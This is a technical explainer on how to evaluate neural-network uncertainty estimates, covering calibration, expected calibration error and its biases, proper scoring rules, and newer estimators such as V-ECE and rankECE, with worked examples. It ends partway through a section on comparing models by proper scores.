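# Evaluating the uncertainty estimates of deep networks: common errors and the case for simple baselines

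## What is an uncertainty estimate, and what makes one good?

A deep neural network is a function built from many layers of simple operations. Training adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs fit a set of examples. The network can then output a label such as "cat" for a photograph, or a price for a description of a house. An uncertainty estimate indicates how wrong that output may be. For a label, it is usually a probability for each possible class. For a quantity such as a price, it may be a range or a probability density, often given as a mean and a variance.

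These estimates matter because people and machines act on them. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) describes a self-driving car that should rely more on its other sensors when its camera network cannot confidently tell whether an obstacle is present, and a diagnostic system that passes doubtful cases to a doctor. Both arrangements fail if the network assigns 99% probability to answers that are wrong one time in five. Researchers have proposed many methods for making the probabilities more trustworthy, and judging those methods requires a definition of a good probability and a way to measure it.

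### From raw outputs to confidence

A classifier with $K$ classes produces $K$ raw outputs, called logits, which can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a network outputs logits of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and fox. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which sum to 11.11, so the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network predicts "cat", and the largest probability, 0.67, is its confidence.

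One reason to read that number as the chance of being right is that training usually minimises the negative log-likelihood (NLL), the average of minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. In expectation, the NLL is lowest only when the network's probabilities equal the true ones. A finite training set weakens this guarantee. Guo and colleagues point out that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower its training loss by pushing its probabilities closer to 1.

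Another problem is that softmax outputs add up to 1 for any input, even one unlike the training data. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, wrote that these outputs are "often erroneously interpreted as model confidence". They sketched a two-class problem in which a point far from all the training data receives a probability of 1 for one class. Softmax confidence may therefore not match the chance that a prediction is right, so it needs to be checked against outcomes.

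### Calibration

The most common check is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Formally, if $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted class, $\hat{P}$ the confidence and $Y$ the true class, a network is perfectly calibrated when

$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

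Confidence varies continuously, so a test set rarely contains many predictions with exactly the same value. Evaluators therefore sort predictions into bins of similar confidence. A reliability diagram plots the accuracy in each bin against confidence. The points lie along the diagonal if the network is calibrated and below it if the network is overconfident. The diagram doesn't show how many predictions each bin holds, so a large gap between accuracy and confidence may affect very few predictions.

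Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. With $n$ predictions in $M$ bins, and $B_m$ standing for the predictions in bin $m$,

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Here $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of correct predictions in the bin. The term $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$ is the mean probability that the network gave to the class it predicted, whether or not that class was right. Ten invented predictions, sorted into bins of width 0.2, show the arithmetic:

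| Bin | Confidences | Mean confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4–0.6 | 0.50, 0.60 | 0.55 | 1 of 2 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 0.65, 0.70, 0.75 | 0.70 | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.3 × 0.03 = 0.01 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 0.85, 0.85, 0.90, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.90 | 3 of 5 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.15 |

The ECE is 0.17, or 17%, and nearly all of it comes from the most confident answers.

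### Sharpness and proper scoring rules

A calibrated forecast is not necessarily useful. For example, in a town where half the mornings are cloudy and half are clear, rain might follow 80% of the cloudy mornings and 20% of the clear ones, so that it rains on half of all days. A forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated but doesn't tell residents which days are more likely to be wet. Meteorologists call this constant forecast the climatology. In *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, Bröcker (2008) observes that it is always reliable (his word for calibrated), although few people would call it informative.

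The constant forecast lacks sharpness, which is the concentration of the predicted probabilities on few outcomes. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) proposed that forecasters should maximise sharpness subject to calibration. It supported the proposal with a simulation of 10,000 forecasts, in which an ideal forecaster who saw the current state of the atmosphere and a climatological forecaster who ignored it both passed a standard graphical test of calibration.

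A proper scoring rule takes account of calibration and informativeness together. It is a score whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports the true probabilities; for a strictly proper rule, no other report does as well. The NLL is one such rule. The Brier score is another:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_k - t_k)^2,$$

where $t_k$ is 1 for the class that occurred and 0 for the rest, and the result is averaged over all predictions. Lower is better for both. The two differ in how they treat bad mistakes: the NLL grows without limit as the probability given to the actual outcome approaches zero, whereas the Brier score cannot exceed 1 with two classes.

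In the rainy town, three forecasters would earn these scores in the long run:

| Forecaster | Chance of rain, cloudy / clear | ECE | Brier score | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.693 |
| Informed | 0.80 / 0.20 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.500 |
| Overconfident | 0.95 / 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.183 | 0.640 |

The base-rate forecaster ties with the informed one and beats the overconfident one on ECE, but it comes last on both proper scores. A resident deciding whether to carry an umbrella would probably also rank it last, since even the overconfident forecaster separates wet days from dry ones.

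The Brier score splits into parts that account for this ranking:

$$\text{Brier score} = \text{uncertainty} - \text{resolution} + \text{reliability}.$$

Uncertainty is the score that the base rate would earn, here 0.25, and no forecaster can change it. *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning* (2022) notes that climatology can serve as the simplest benchmark. Resolution measures how far the frequency of rain, given each forecast, is from the base rate. For both the informed and the overconfident forecaster, the frequencies are 0.8 and 0.2, each 0.3 away from 0.5, so resolution is 0.3² = 0.09. For the base-rate forecaster it is zero. Reliability is the average squared gap between forecast and frequency, so a larger value is worse, despite the name. It is zero for the two calibrated forecasters and 0.15² = 0.0225 for the overconfident one. The overconfident forecaster's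 score is therefore 0.25 − 0.09 + 0.0225 = 0.1825.

Sharpness, unlike resolution, depends on the forecasts alone. The overconfident forecaster is therefore the sharpest of the three, but the extra sharpness adds no resolution. Bröcker proved that the same three-way split holds for every strictly proper score when the number of possible outcomes is finite, which covers the NLL of a classifier. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) explain in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that ECE, by contrast, does not arise from the decomposition of any proper scoring rule.

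### Two sources of uncertainty, three kinds of test data

A probability of 0.5 can reflect aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the outcome itself, as with a fair coin, or epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data or knowledge. More training data can reduce epistemic uncertainty but will not remove aleatoric uncertainty.

One way to tell aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty is to train several networks on the same data and compare their predictions. Suppose every network gives "cat" a probability of 0.5. Their agreement suggests that the picture itself is ambiguous, which is aleatoric uncertainty. Now suppose half of them give "cat" a probability of 1 and the other half a probability of 0. The average is still 0.5, but the disagreement suggests epistemic uncertainty. A common formula separates the two using entropy, $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, which is largest when all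 classes are equally probable. The entropy of the averaged prediction is the total uncertainty, the average entropy of the separate predictions is the aleatoric part, and the remainder is the epistemic part. By this formula, the uncertainty is entirely aleatoric in the first example and entirely epistemic in the second.

*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, a survey by Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), calls this division a modelling convention, because the same variability can fall on either side depending on the model and its inputs. In the rainy town, the 20% of cloudy mornings that stay dry look like pure chance to a forecaster who sees only the sky, but a barometer might make some of them predictable.

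Test data also differ in how closely they resemble the training data:

- Ordinary, or in-distribution, test data come from the same source as the training data. A researcher typically sets aside part of a collection of photographs and tests on that part.
- Shifted data differ from the training data, but the right answer is still one of the known classes. Blurred or rotated versions of the test photographs are typical, and a good network should become less confident as its accuracy falls.
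- Out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from another source altogether, often with none of the known labels. Ovadia and colleagues, for example, showed pictures of house numbers to networks trained to recognise ten kinds of animal and vehicle.

When none of the available labels is correct, accuracy and ECE are meaningless, so evaluators check whether confidence falls or entropy rises. Papers differ in how they use the term "out-of-domain". *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues, 2020) uses it for both corrupted images and foreign datasets, so a claim about "OOD performance" can refer to either.

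### The main neural-network methods

Temperature scaling divides the logits of a trained network by a single number $T$ before the softmax, with $T$ chosen to minimize NLL on held-out data. A $T$ above 1 makes the probabilities more even. The scaling keeps the classes in the same order, so accuracy does not change.

Dropout is a training technique that randomly switches off some of a network's units. In Monte Carlo dropout, Gal and Ghahramani keep dropout on at prediction time, run each input through the network many times and average the results. They derive this procedure as an approximation to a deep Gaussian process (a layered version of a probability distribution over functions).

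*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) trains several networks independently, each from different random starting weights, and averages their predicted probabilities. It recommends five networks by default, which requires five times as much computation for training and prediction as a single network.

A Bayesian neural network replaces the single set of weights with a probability distribution over weights given the training data, called the posterior, and averages predictions over that distribution. The posterior cannot be computed exactly for networks of practical size, so the next two methods approximate it.

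Training a variational Bayesian network means searching a simple family of distributions for the one closest to the posterior. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues, 2015) describes a version that learns a mean and a spread for every weight, which doubles the number of parameters.

The Laplace approximation centres a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution on the weights of an ordinarily trained network. The distribution is wider in directions where the loss curves more gently. The method requires no retraining, and *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021) describes a variant that needs little computation because it applies the approximation only to the last layer.

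### How calibration became a standard topic

Forecasters had studied calibration for decades before it became a routine concern in deep learning. In 2005 Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that the neural networks of the time typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class problems. Guo and colleagues showed in 2017 that this no longer held. On CIFAR-100, a set of small colour images in 100 classes, LeNet, a five-layer network from the 1990s, had an ECE of 4.9%. A modern 110-layer ResNet was far more accurate but had an ECE of 16.5%.

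They also varied the network's design and training one factor at a time. Calibration was worse in deeper and wider networks, with batch normalisation (a technique that stabilises training), and with weaker penalties on large weights, though the team did not claim to have shown that these factors were the cause. One training run suggested that a network can become miscalibrated by gaining accuracy in ways that make its probabilities worse. Late in training, the ResNet's error on test images fell from 29% to 27% while its NLL on the same images got worse.

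Temperature scaling, which takes a fraction of a second to fit, cut the ResNet's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. On the image datasets it generally did better than more flexible corrections with many more parameters. In the rainy town, dividing the overconfident forecaster's logits by about 2.1 turns 0.95 into 0.80 and 0.05 into 0.20, which are the informed forecaster's probabilities, so rescaling repairs this forecaster's reliability. It can't give the base-rate forecaster any resolution, because that forecaster's logits for rain and no rain are equal and stay equal at every temperature.

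*On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) describes temperature scaling as arguably the most common calibration method and reports that the fitted temperature is usually above 1. However, Gillis and Trappenberg, citing *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), report that newer networks are often better calibrated without any correction than the networks whose poor calibration, diagnosed in 2017, prompted this research.

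### Why evaluation is difficult

Uncertainty estimates are harder to check than accuracy because test examples come with correct labels but not correct probabilities. If a network gives "cat" a probability of 0.7 and the photograph does show a cat, the true probability could still be 0.7, 0.9 or 0.2. Gneiting and colleagues write that in forecasting generally, the true distribution remains hypothetical, so any evaluation can use only the forecasts and outcomes. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues describe the same obstacle for neural networks.

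Evaluators therefore average over many predictions, and each way of averaging has drawbacks. ECE groups predictions by confidence, even when the cases are very different. In the rainy town, it puts mornings with an 80% chance of rain in the same group as mornings with a 20% chance, and a forecast of 50% looks perfect for that group. ECE also has other defects, including that its value depends on the choice of bins. A proper score needs no bins, but its best attainable value is unknown outside invented examples. The informed forecaster's Brier score of 0.16 is the lowest possible for someone who sees only the sky, but we can't tell from the score alone whether a better instrument could lower it to 0.10. Such a score is useful mainly for comparison with another model's score on the same data, and almost any method can look good if the other model is weak.

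## Why is expected calibration error an unreliable way to rank models?

ECE is the most widely reported measure of calibration, and papers often treat a lower value as evidence of a better method. The reported value is only an estimate, though. The quantity behind it is the true calibration error,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\bigl|\,\mathbb{P}(\text{correct}\mid \hat{P}) - \hat{P}\,\bigr|,$$

which averages, over all predictions, the gap between a confidence $\hat{P}$ and the chance of being right at exactly that confidence. Sampling noise tends to make the binned value too high, and errors that cancel within a bin make it too low. A ranking would survive if these mistakes were the same size for every model, but they are not.

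### Noise makes calibrated models look miscalibrated

Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated and all its confidences lie near 0.8. An evaluator sorts 1,000 test predictions into 15 bins with equal numbers of predictions, about 67 in each. Every prediction has an 80% chance of being right, so the accuracy in a bin varies around 0.8 with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{66.7}} \approx 0.049.$$

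ECE uses the absolute gap, so a bin that is too accurate by luck doesn't offset one that is too inaccurate. The average absolute value of a normal variable centred on zero is $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$ times its standard deviation, which gives an expected gap of 0.039 in every bin. The expected ECE is therefore also 0.039, although the true error is zero. With $n$ predictions, $M$ equally filled bins and confidences near $p$, the same steps give

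$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ECE}] \approx \sqrt{\frac{2\,M\,p(1-p)}{\pi\, n}}.$$

| Perfectly calibrated model | 1,000 test points | 10,000 test points |
|---|---|---|
| Confidences near 0.80, 15 bins | 0.039 | 0.012 |
| Confidences near 0.95, 15 bins | 0.021 | 0.007 |
| Confidences near 0.80, 100 bins | 0.101 | 0.032 |

Published gains are often of this size. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019) reports an ECE of 0.024 for an uncorrected network on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes and 10,000 test images. Histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with the accuracy observed at similar confidences on held-out data, lowered it to 0.007, and a variant that treats each class separately lowered it to 0.013. The difference of 0.006 could be real, since two methods tested on the same images share some of their noise, but both values are close to what a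 perfectly calibrated model might score. The drop from 16.5% to 1.3% that Guo and colleagues obtained with temperature scaling is far too large to be noise, though the remaining 1.3% may be mostly noise.

The bias can also reverse a ranking. A second model with confidences near 0.95 that is right 94% of the time has a true calibration error of 0.01. Its expected ECE on 1,000 points is about 0.025, which is lower than the perfectly calibrated model's 0.039 because measured accuracy varies less by chance when true accuracy is close to 1. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, and Ashukha and colleagues both warn that the bias may differ between models.

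In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) studied the bias of expected calibration error on realistic outputs by fitting curves to the confidences and accuracies of ten image classifiers. They used these curves to generate artificial test sets with a known calibration error. The bias was greatest for perfectly calibrated models, which are the models calibration research aims to produce. In a further simulation with evenly spread confidences, they needed more than 10,000 test points to detect an error of 2%. With fewer than 500 points, they could reliably detect only errors above 10%.

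They also asked whether temperature scaling, histogram binning or isotonic regression (a fitted step function that never decreases) worked best for each of the ten classifiers. Binned ECE matched their reference answer for three classifiers, and their own estimator matched it for seven. Their estimator assumes that accuracy rises with confidence, as it does in the fitted curves behind the reference answer, so the comparison may make the estimator look better than it is.

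### Errors inside a bin can cancel

A larger test set reduces the noise in ECE but doesn't stop errors within a bin from cancelling. Suppose that half the predictions in a bin have a confidence of 0.6 and are right 80% of the time, while the other half have a confidence of 0.8 and are right 60% of the time. The bin's mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.7, so it adds nothing to the binned ECE. The true calibration error in the bin is 0.2, because every confidence is either 0.2 too low or 0.2 too high.

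The problem can arise even without wide bins. Nixon and colleagues give a two-class example with ten bins, in which 450 predictions have a confidence of 0.52 and are all wrong, and 550 have a confidence of 0.58 and are all right. All 1,000 fall in the 0.5–0.6 bin, where the mean confidence is 0.553 and the accuracy is 0.55. The ECE is therefore 0.003, although the true calibration error is 0.465.

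Kumar and colleagues proved that no choice of bins guarantees a binned error close to the true calibration error. For any set of bins and any model with a continuous range of outputs between 0 and 1, they constructed a data distribution with a binned error of 0 and a true error of at least 0.49. All outputs lie close to 0.5. Within each bin, the outcome is always 1 for the lower outputs and always 0 for the higher ones, in proportions that make the average outcome equal the average output. They also showed that, with unlimited data, the binned error never exceeds the true error, and splitting a bin never lowers the binned error.

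Researchers tested whether cancellation occurs in practice by recalibrating a network trained on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. They measured its calibration error on 25,000 images using the root of the mean squared gap, a measure related to ECE. The error was about 0.02 with 15 bins, but at least twice as large with finer bins. A similar experiment with ordinary ECE on the smaller CIFAR-10 test set was inconclusive because the error bars were too wide.

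Calibration errors cancel only when the same bin contains both overconfident and underconfident predictions. If a network is overconfident at every confidence level, binned ECE equals the true error once the test set is large enough. Cancellation is a greater risk when researchers compare recalibration methods, because the errors that remain after recalibration are small and may lie on both sides of the diagonal in a reliability diagram.

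### The result depends on how the evaluator sets up the bins

Finer bins reduce cancellation but increase the bias from noise, so no number of bins suits every model. Roelofs and colleagues found that the best number grows with the size of the test set and depends on the model's confidences and accuracies, which vary from one comparison to the next.

The placement of bin edges also affects the estimate. Expected calibration error is usually computed with 15 bins of equal width. Modern networks make most of their predictions with confidence near 1, so one or two bins hold nearly all the data and the others hold too few cases to estimate accuracy without a lot of noise. Bins with equal numbers of predictions avoid this, and they consistently gave less biased estimates in simulations by Roelofs and colleagues.

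A third choice is the norm used to average the gaps. ECE uses the mean absolute gap (the L1 norm), while other studies use the root mean squared gap (the L2 norm), which gives large gaps more weight. Suppose model A has a gap of 0.05 everywhere, and model B is perfectly calibrated on 90% of its predictions but has a gap of 0.30 on the rest. Model B has the lower L1 error (0.03 versus 0.05) but the higher L2 error (0.095 versus 0.05). Which model is better depends on whether rare large errors do more harm than common small ones.

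Nixon and colleagues tested how much the ranking of methods depends on how calibration error is computed. They combined five two-way choices, including bin placement and norm, into 32 measures, and used each to rank eight recalibration methods for one CIFAR-10 network. Six of the methods came first under at least one measure, so a researcher free to pick the measure could have reported any of those six as the best. Changing only the bins, from equal-width to equal-count, moved temperature scaling from first under ordinary ECE to fifth. The rankings have no error bars, so noise may explain some of the differences between them.

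The ranking of models by expected calibration error also depends on the number of bins. As the number varied from 10 to 50, the average agreement between the resulting rankings was 0.59 with equal-count bins and 0.37 with equal-width bins, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

Even the published definition of expected calibration error varies. Ashukha and colleagues define a bin's confidence as the average probability of the correct label, while Guo and colleagues use the predicted label. Taken literally, the first definition penalises a perfectly calibrated model. If a two-class model has a confidence of 0.8 and is right 80% of the time, the correct label receives an average probability of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, which is 0.12 below the model's accuracy.

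### Ordinary ECE covers only the top class

ECE uses the largest of the $K$ class probabilities and ignores the other $K-1$. Kumar and colleagues describe a medical system that gives a patient a 50% chance of a benign tumour, a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer and a 40% chance of some other condition. A doctor may care most about whether the 10% is right, but that probability has no effect on ECE.

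Computing calibration error separately for each class is a more demanding test, and it can change how well a method appears to work. On ImageNet, Nixon and colleagues found that histogram binning cut ordinary ECE by 78%, from 0.067 to 0.015, but cut the class-by-class error by only 19%, from 0.224 to 0.181. The class-by-class estimate is also less precise, because the standard ImageNet test set has only 50 images per class, so some of that 0.181 is probably noise.

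They proposed an adaptive calibration error (ACE), which covers every class and uses equal-count bins:

$$\mathrm{ACE} = \frac{1}{KR}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(r,k)-\mathrm{conf}(r,k)\bigr|.$$

For each class $k$, the evaluator sorts the probabilities given to that class into $R$ bins. $\mathrm{conf}(r,k)$ is the mean probability in bin $r$, and $\mathrm{acc}(r,k)$ is the share of cases in the bin that belong to class $k$. With many classes, most of these probabilities are close to zero and dominate the average. The thresholded version, TACE, leaves out probabilities below a cutoff such as 0.01.

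TACE fixes some defects of ECE but has not produced stable rankings. Ashukha and colleagues used it to compare ways of building ensembles on CIFAR-100, after setting each method's temperature to its best value. The ranking changed with the cutoff and the number of bins. They concluded that TACE is useful for examining one model but not for comparing several.

### No estimator works without assumptions

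A cleverer estimator can't solve the problem completely. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, state a limit that applies to every estimator, with or without bins. They consider a model $f$ that gives the probability of one of two outcomes, $Y = 1$ rather than $Y = 0$, and define its squared calibration error as

$$\mathrm{CE}_2(f)=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\bigl(\mathbb{P}(Y=1\mid f(X))-f(X)\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

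Suppose the model's possible outputs include an interval around some value $c$, however narrow. Then for any estimator $\hat{E}_n$ based on $n$ test cases,

$$\sup_{P}\,\Bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[\hat{E}_n]-\mathrm{CE}_2(f)\Bigr|\;\ge\;\frac{c(1-c)}{2},$$

where the supremum runs over all possible distributions $P$ of inputs and outcomes. At $c = 0.5$ the bound is 0.125. The sample size does not appear on the right-hand side, so more data cannot lower the bound.

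Expected calibration error is an unreliable way to rank models because a calibrated model and a badly miscalibrated one can produce the same data. Suppose a model's outputs all lie very close to 0.5. If a fair coin decides every outcome, the model is calibrated and its squared calibration error is 0. If instead each exact output value has a fixed outcome, and zeros and ones alternate so finely that any small range of outputs contains both equally often, every prediction is off by 0.5 and the squared calibration error is 0.25. When no output value occurs twice in the test set, the data look the same in both cases. An estimator therefore gives the same answer on average in both, and that average is off by at least 0.125 in one of them.

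A real network's accuracy is unlikely to jump like this between neighbouring confidences. If accuracy changes smoothly with confidence, evaluators can estimate the calibration error well. In practice, the theorem means that every estimate depends on some assumption about how accuracy varies with confidence, and binned ECE makes that assumption implicitly through the choice of bins.

Another solution is to change the model. The theorem doesn't apply to a model with a limited set of outputs, because the same outputs recur in the test data. Kumar and colleagues therefore designed a correction that fits a smooth function to the confidences, as temperature scaling does, and then rounds each result to the average value in its bin. Rounding reduces sharpness a little but makes the calibration error measurable. On CIFAR-10, with 100 bins per class, the remaining error was 35% lower than with histogram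 binning.

### Subtracting the noise

Evaluators who keep the bins can estimate the noise bias and subtract it. Kumar and colleagues analysed a debiased estimator from meteorology for the squared error. If bin $m$ holds $n_m$ of the $n$ predictions, with accuracy $a_m$ and mean confidence $c_m$, it is

$$\sum_{m}\frac{n_m}{n}\left[(a_m-c_m)^2-\frac{a_m(1-a_m)}{n_m-1}\right].$$

The subtracted term estimates how large the squared gap would be from chance alone. For the calibrated model with 1,000 test points, the uncorrected squared error and the correction both average 0.0024, so the corrected error averages zero. Kumar and colleagues proved that, with this correction, the number of test points needed for a given relative accuracy grows with the square root of the number of bins rather than with the number of bins. For ordinary ECE, where no simple formula exists, they simulate the noise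 and subtract its average. That version worked well on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but they offer no proof for it.

Roelofs and colleagues proposed an alternative that increases the number of equal-count bins one at a time until accuracy no longer rises from each bin to the next. It had the least bias on realistic models, while the debiased estimator was better on perfectly calibrated ones. Both were better than ordinary ECE, but neither can detect errors that cancel out within a bin.

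### Smoothing and distance from calibration

Other researchers replace bins with a kernel, a function that gives nearby predictions more weight than distant ones. This removes the bin edges, but the evaluator must still choose how widely to smooth. Roelofs and colleagues compared estimators and found that one kernel estimator had the least bias on perfectly calibrated models but by far the most on realistic ones.

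Smoothing also addresses a more basic problem, which is that true calibration error can jump when predictions barely change. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (Chidambaram, McSwiggen and colleagues, 2024) analyses these jumps. In the rainy town, the base-rate forecaster always announces a 50% chance of rain and has a calibration error of 0. Suppose she switches to 50.1% on cloudy mornings and 49.9% on clear ones. It rains on 80% of the cloudy mornings and 20% of the clear ones, so her calibration error rises to 0.299, even though her forecasts have become slightly more informative and her Brier score has improved a little.

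Distance from calibration avoids the jump. It measures how far a model's predictions are from those of the nearest perfectly calibrated model. The forecaster who announces 50.1% and 49.9% is 0.001 away from the constant forecast, so her distance is at most 0.001. Smooth ECE, a kernel-based measure that chooses its smoothing automatically, gives results consistent with this distance and has its own reliability diagram. A related family of kernel measures checks whether the errors $Y - f(X)$ follow any smooth pattern in the predictions. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) points out that such measures define new quantities instead of estimating the old one. A model can have a small distance from calibration even if its stated probabilities don't match the frequencies at each exact value.

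### V-ECE, a one-sided estimate

Berta and colleagues use held-out data to avoid the upward bias. They start from the fact that a model's calibration error equals the largest improvement anyone could achieve by recalibrating its predictions, if they measure the improvement with a suitable loss. For two outcomes and the absolute error, the procedure has three steps:

1. Split the test set into five parts. Fit a recalibration function $\hat{g}$ on four of them, and apply it to the predictions in the fifth.
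2. Give each case in the fifth part a score of $Y - f(X)$ if $\hat{g}$ raised the prediction and $f(X) - Y$ if it lowered it.
3. Repeat until every part has served as the fifth, and average the scores.

The expected score at a prediction is the true gap if $\hat{g}$ moves the prediction in the right direction, and minus the gap if it moves it the wrong way. Mistakes in $\hat{g}$ can therefore only lower the expected score, so V-ECE is, on average, a lower bound on the true calibration error. For a perfectly calibrated model, its average is zero. Berta and colleagues report negative estimates as zero, which raises that average slightly.

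The method was tested on the predictions of 344 classifiers for tabular data, with artificial outcomes generated from fitted curves so that the true errors were known. For two-class models, most estimators that fit and score on the same data overestimated the absolute error on 69% to 98% of the test sets, while versions of V-ECE did so on 13% to 34%. With more than two classes, V-ECE was the most accurate estimator tested.

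The two-class results are less favourable. The median true error was 0.012, as small as the noise in the example with 10,000 test points. V-ECE and ordinary ECE with 15 equal-count bins did not differ significantly in how accurately they estimated the absolute error. When Berta and colleagues ranked the eight models on each dataset, estimators that reuse the data did better than V-ECE. An estimator can evidently rank models well if its upward bias is consistent, whereas a lower bound can fall short by different amounts for different models. V-ECE is also weaker on squared error, where it typically recovered only 37% of the true value for two-class models, compared with 84% for the absolute error.

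### rankECE, which compares neighbours

Chatterjee and Barber avoid both bins and fitted functions. Suppose an evaluator could observe two independent outcomes, $Y$ and $Y'$, at exactly the same predicted probability $Z$. The average of $(Y-Z)(Y'-Z)$ would then equal the squared calibration error, because the noise in one outcome is unrelated to the noise in the other. Real data rarely supply such pairs, so rankECE sorts the predictions and treats neighbours as if they were equal:

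$$\widehat{\mathrm{rankECE}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\bigl(Y_{(i)}-Z_{(i)}\bigr)\bigl(Y_{(i+1)}-Z_{(i+1)}\bigr),$$

where $Z_{(1)} \le \dots \le Z_{(n)}$ are the sorted predictions and $Y_{(i)}$ is the outcome that belongs to $Z_{(i)}$. In the cancellation example, taking $Y=1$ to mean a correct answer, neighbours near 0.6 contribute 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 on average, and neighbours near 0.8 contribute (−0.2) × (−0.2) = 0.04. The result is close to 0.04, whose square root is the true error of 0.2.

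Chatterjee and Barber proved that the expected value of rankECE lies between zero and the true squared error. It falls short of the true error by at most $(V+1)/n$, where $V$ is the total variation of the gap between true and stated probability (the sum of its rises and falls as the prediction goes from 0 to 1). In one of their examples, the gap switches between +0.2 and −0.2 in 25 cycles, so the true squared error is 0.04. With 10,000 test points, the expected rankECE is at least 0.038, while ten bins capture at most 0.016. If the gap oscillates quickly enough, rankECE misses it too, as the impossibility theorem requires. The method is also limited to two-outcome problems, such as whether the top answer is correct, and it measures squared error instead of the absolute error behind ordinary ECE.

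On average, rankECE came closer than binned estimates to the true or best available value, both in simulations and on four language models that classify product reviews as positive or negative. However, the binned estimates were not corrected for bias, and averages over 100 repetitions give little indication of how far off a single estimate may be.

A calibration test checks whether a model's error could be zero, so its sensitivity depends on the spread of the estimator. Under perfect calibration, the standard deviation of rankECE is about $\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[Z^2(1-Z)^2]/n}$. With predictions near 0.8 and 10,000 points, this is 0.0016, so a test with a 5% false-alarm rate rejects calibration only when rankECE exceeds 0.0026. A model that is off by 0.05 everywhere has an expected rankECE of 0.0025, so the test would miss the error about half the time. A similar calculation for the debiased estimator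 with 15 equal-count bins gives the same miss rate at a uniform gap of about 0.013. Because rankECE compares pairs of neighbours, it detects finely varying errors that bins hide, but it is much less sensitive to a small, steady bias. Neither test shows which of two miscalibrated models is better.

### Labels that are probabilities

Sometimes the label is itself a probability, such as the share of doctors who judged a scan malignant. Leznik (2026), in *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)*, proposes comparing the mean prediction in each bin with the mean of these soft labels. In a simulation, a model that output exactly the right probabilities had a soft-label error of 0, but its ordinary ECE settled at 0.115 when Leznik used a cutoff to turn the labels into yes or no. The cutoff causes this error because it turns every 60% label into a certain yes. Leznik acknowledges that when outcomes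 occur with the stated probabilities, the ECE of a correct model tends to 0 as the data grow.

### What ECE is still good for

ECE can reliably detect large miscalibration on large test sets. It can jump when predictions change only slightly, but this seems to cause little trouble with real networks. Chidambaram and colleagues added random noise to the logits, which makes the measure continuous, and compared the result with binned ECE for image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The two were nearly identical. However, both measures average over neighbouring predictions, so they could miss the same fine-grained errors.

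ECE is easy to interpret as an average gap in percentage points, so it is useful for deciding whether a model needs recalibration on data like the test set. Evaluators can check for noise by keeping the model's confidences, simulating right and wrong answers with those confidences as the probabilities of being right, and recomputing ECE many times. If the real ECE lies within the range of the simulated values, it gives no evidence of miscalibration. To rank methods that differ by a percentage point or less, a proper score is safer because its average over a test set is an unbiased estimate.

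## Which other scores can compare two models fairly?

A proper score needs no bins, but the order in which it places two models can still depend on something as easy to change as the temperature. Suppose model A chooses between two classes, is right 90% of the time and always reports a confidence of 0.99. Model B is right 85% of the time and always reports 0.85. Model A's NLL is

$$-(0.90 \ln 0.99 + 0.10 \ln 0.01) = 0.470,$$

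while B's is 0.423, so B comes out ahead. Almost all of A's loss comes from its mistakes, each of which costs 4.6. Temperature scaling with a temperature of about 2.1 lowers A's confidence to 0.90 and its NLL to 0.325. Model B is already calibrated, so its best temperature is 1 and its score stays the same. Model A now wins, although neither model has changed a single answer.

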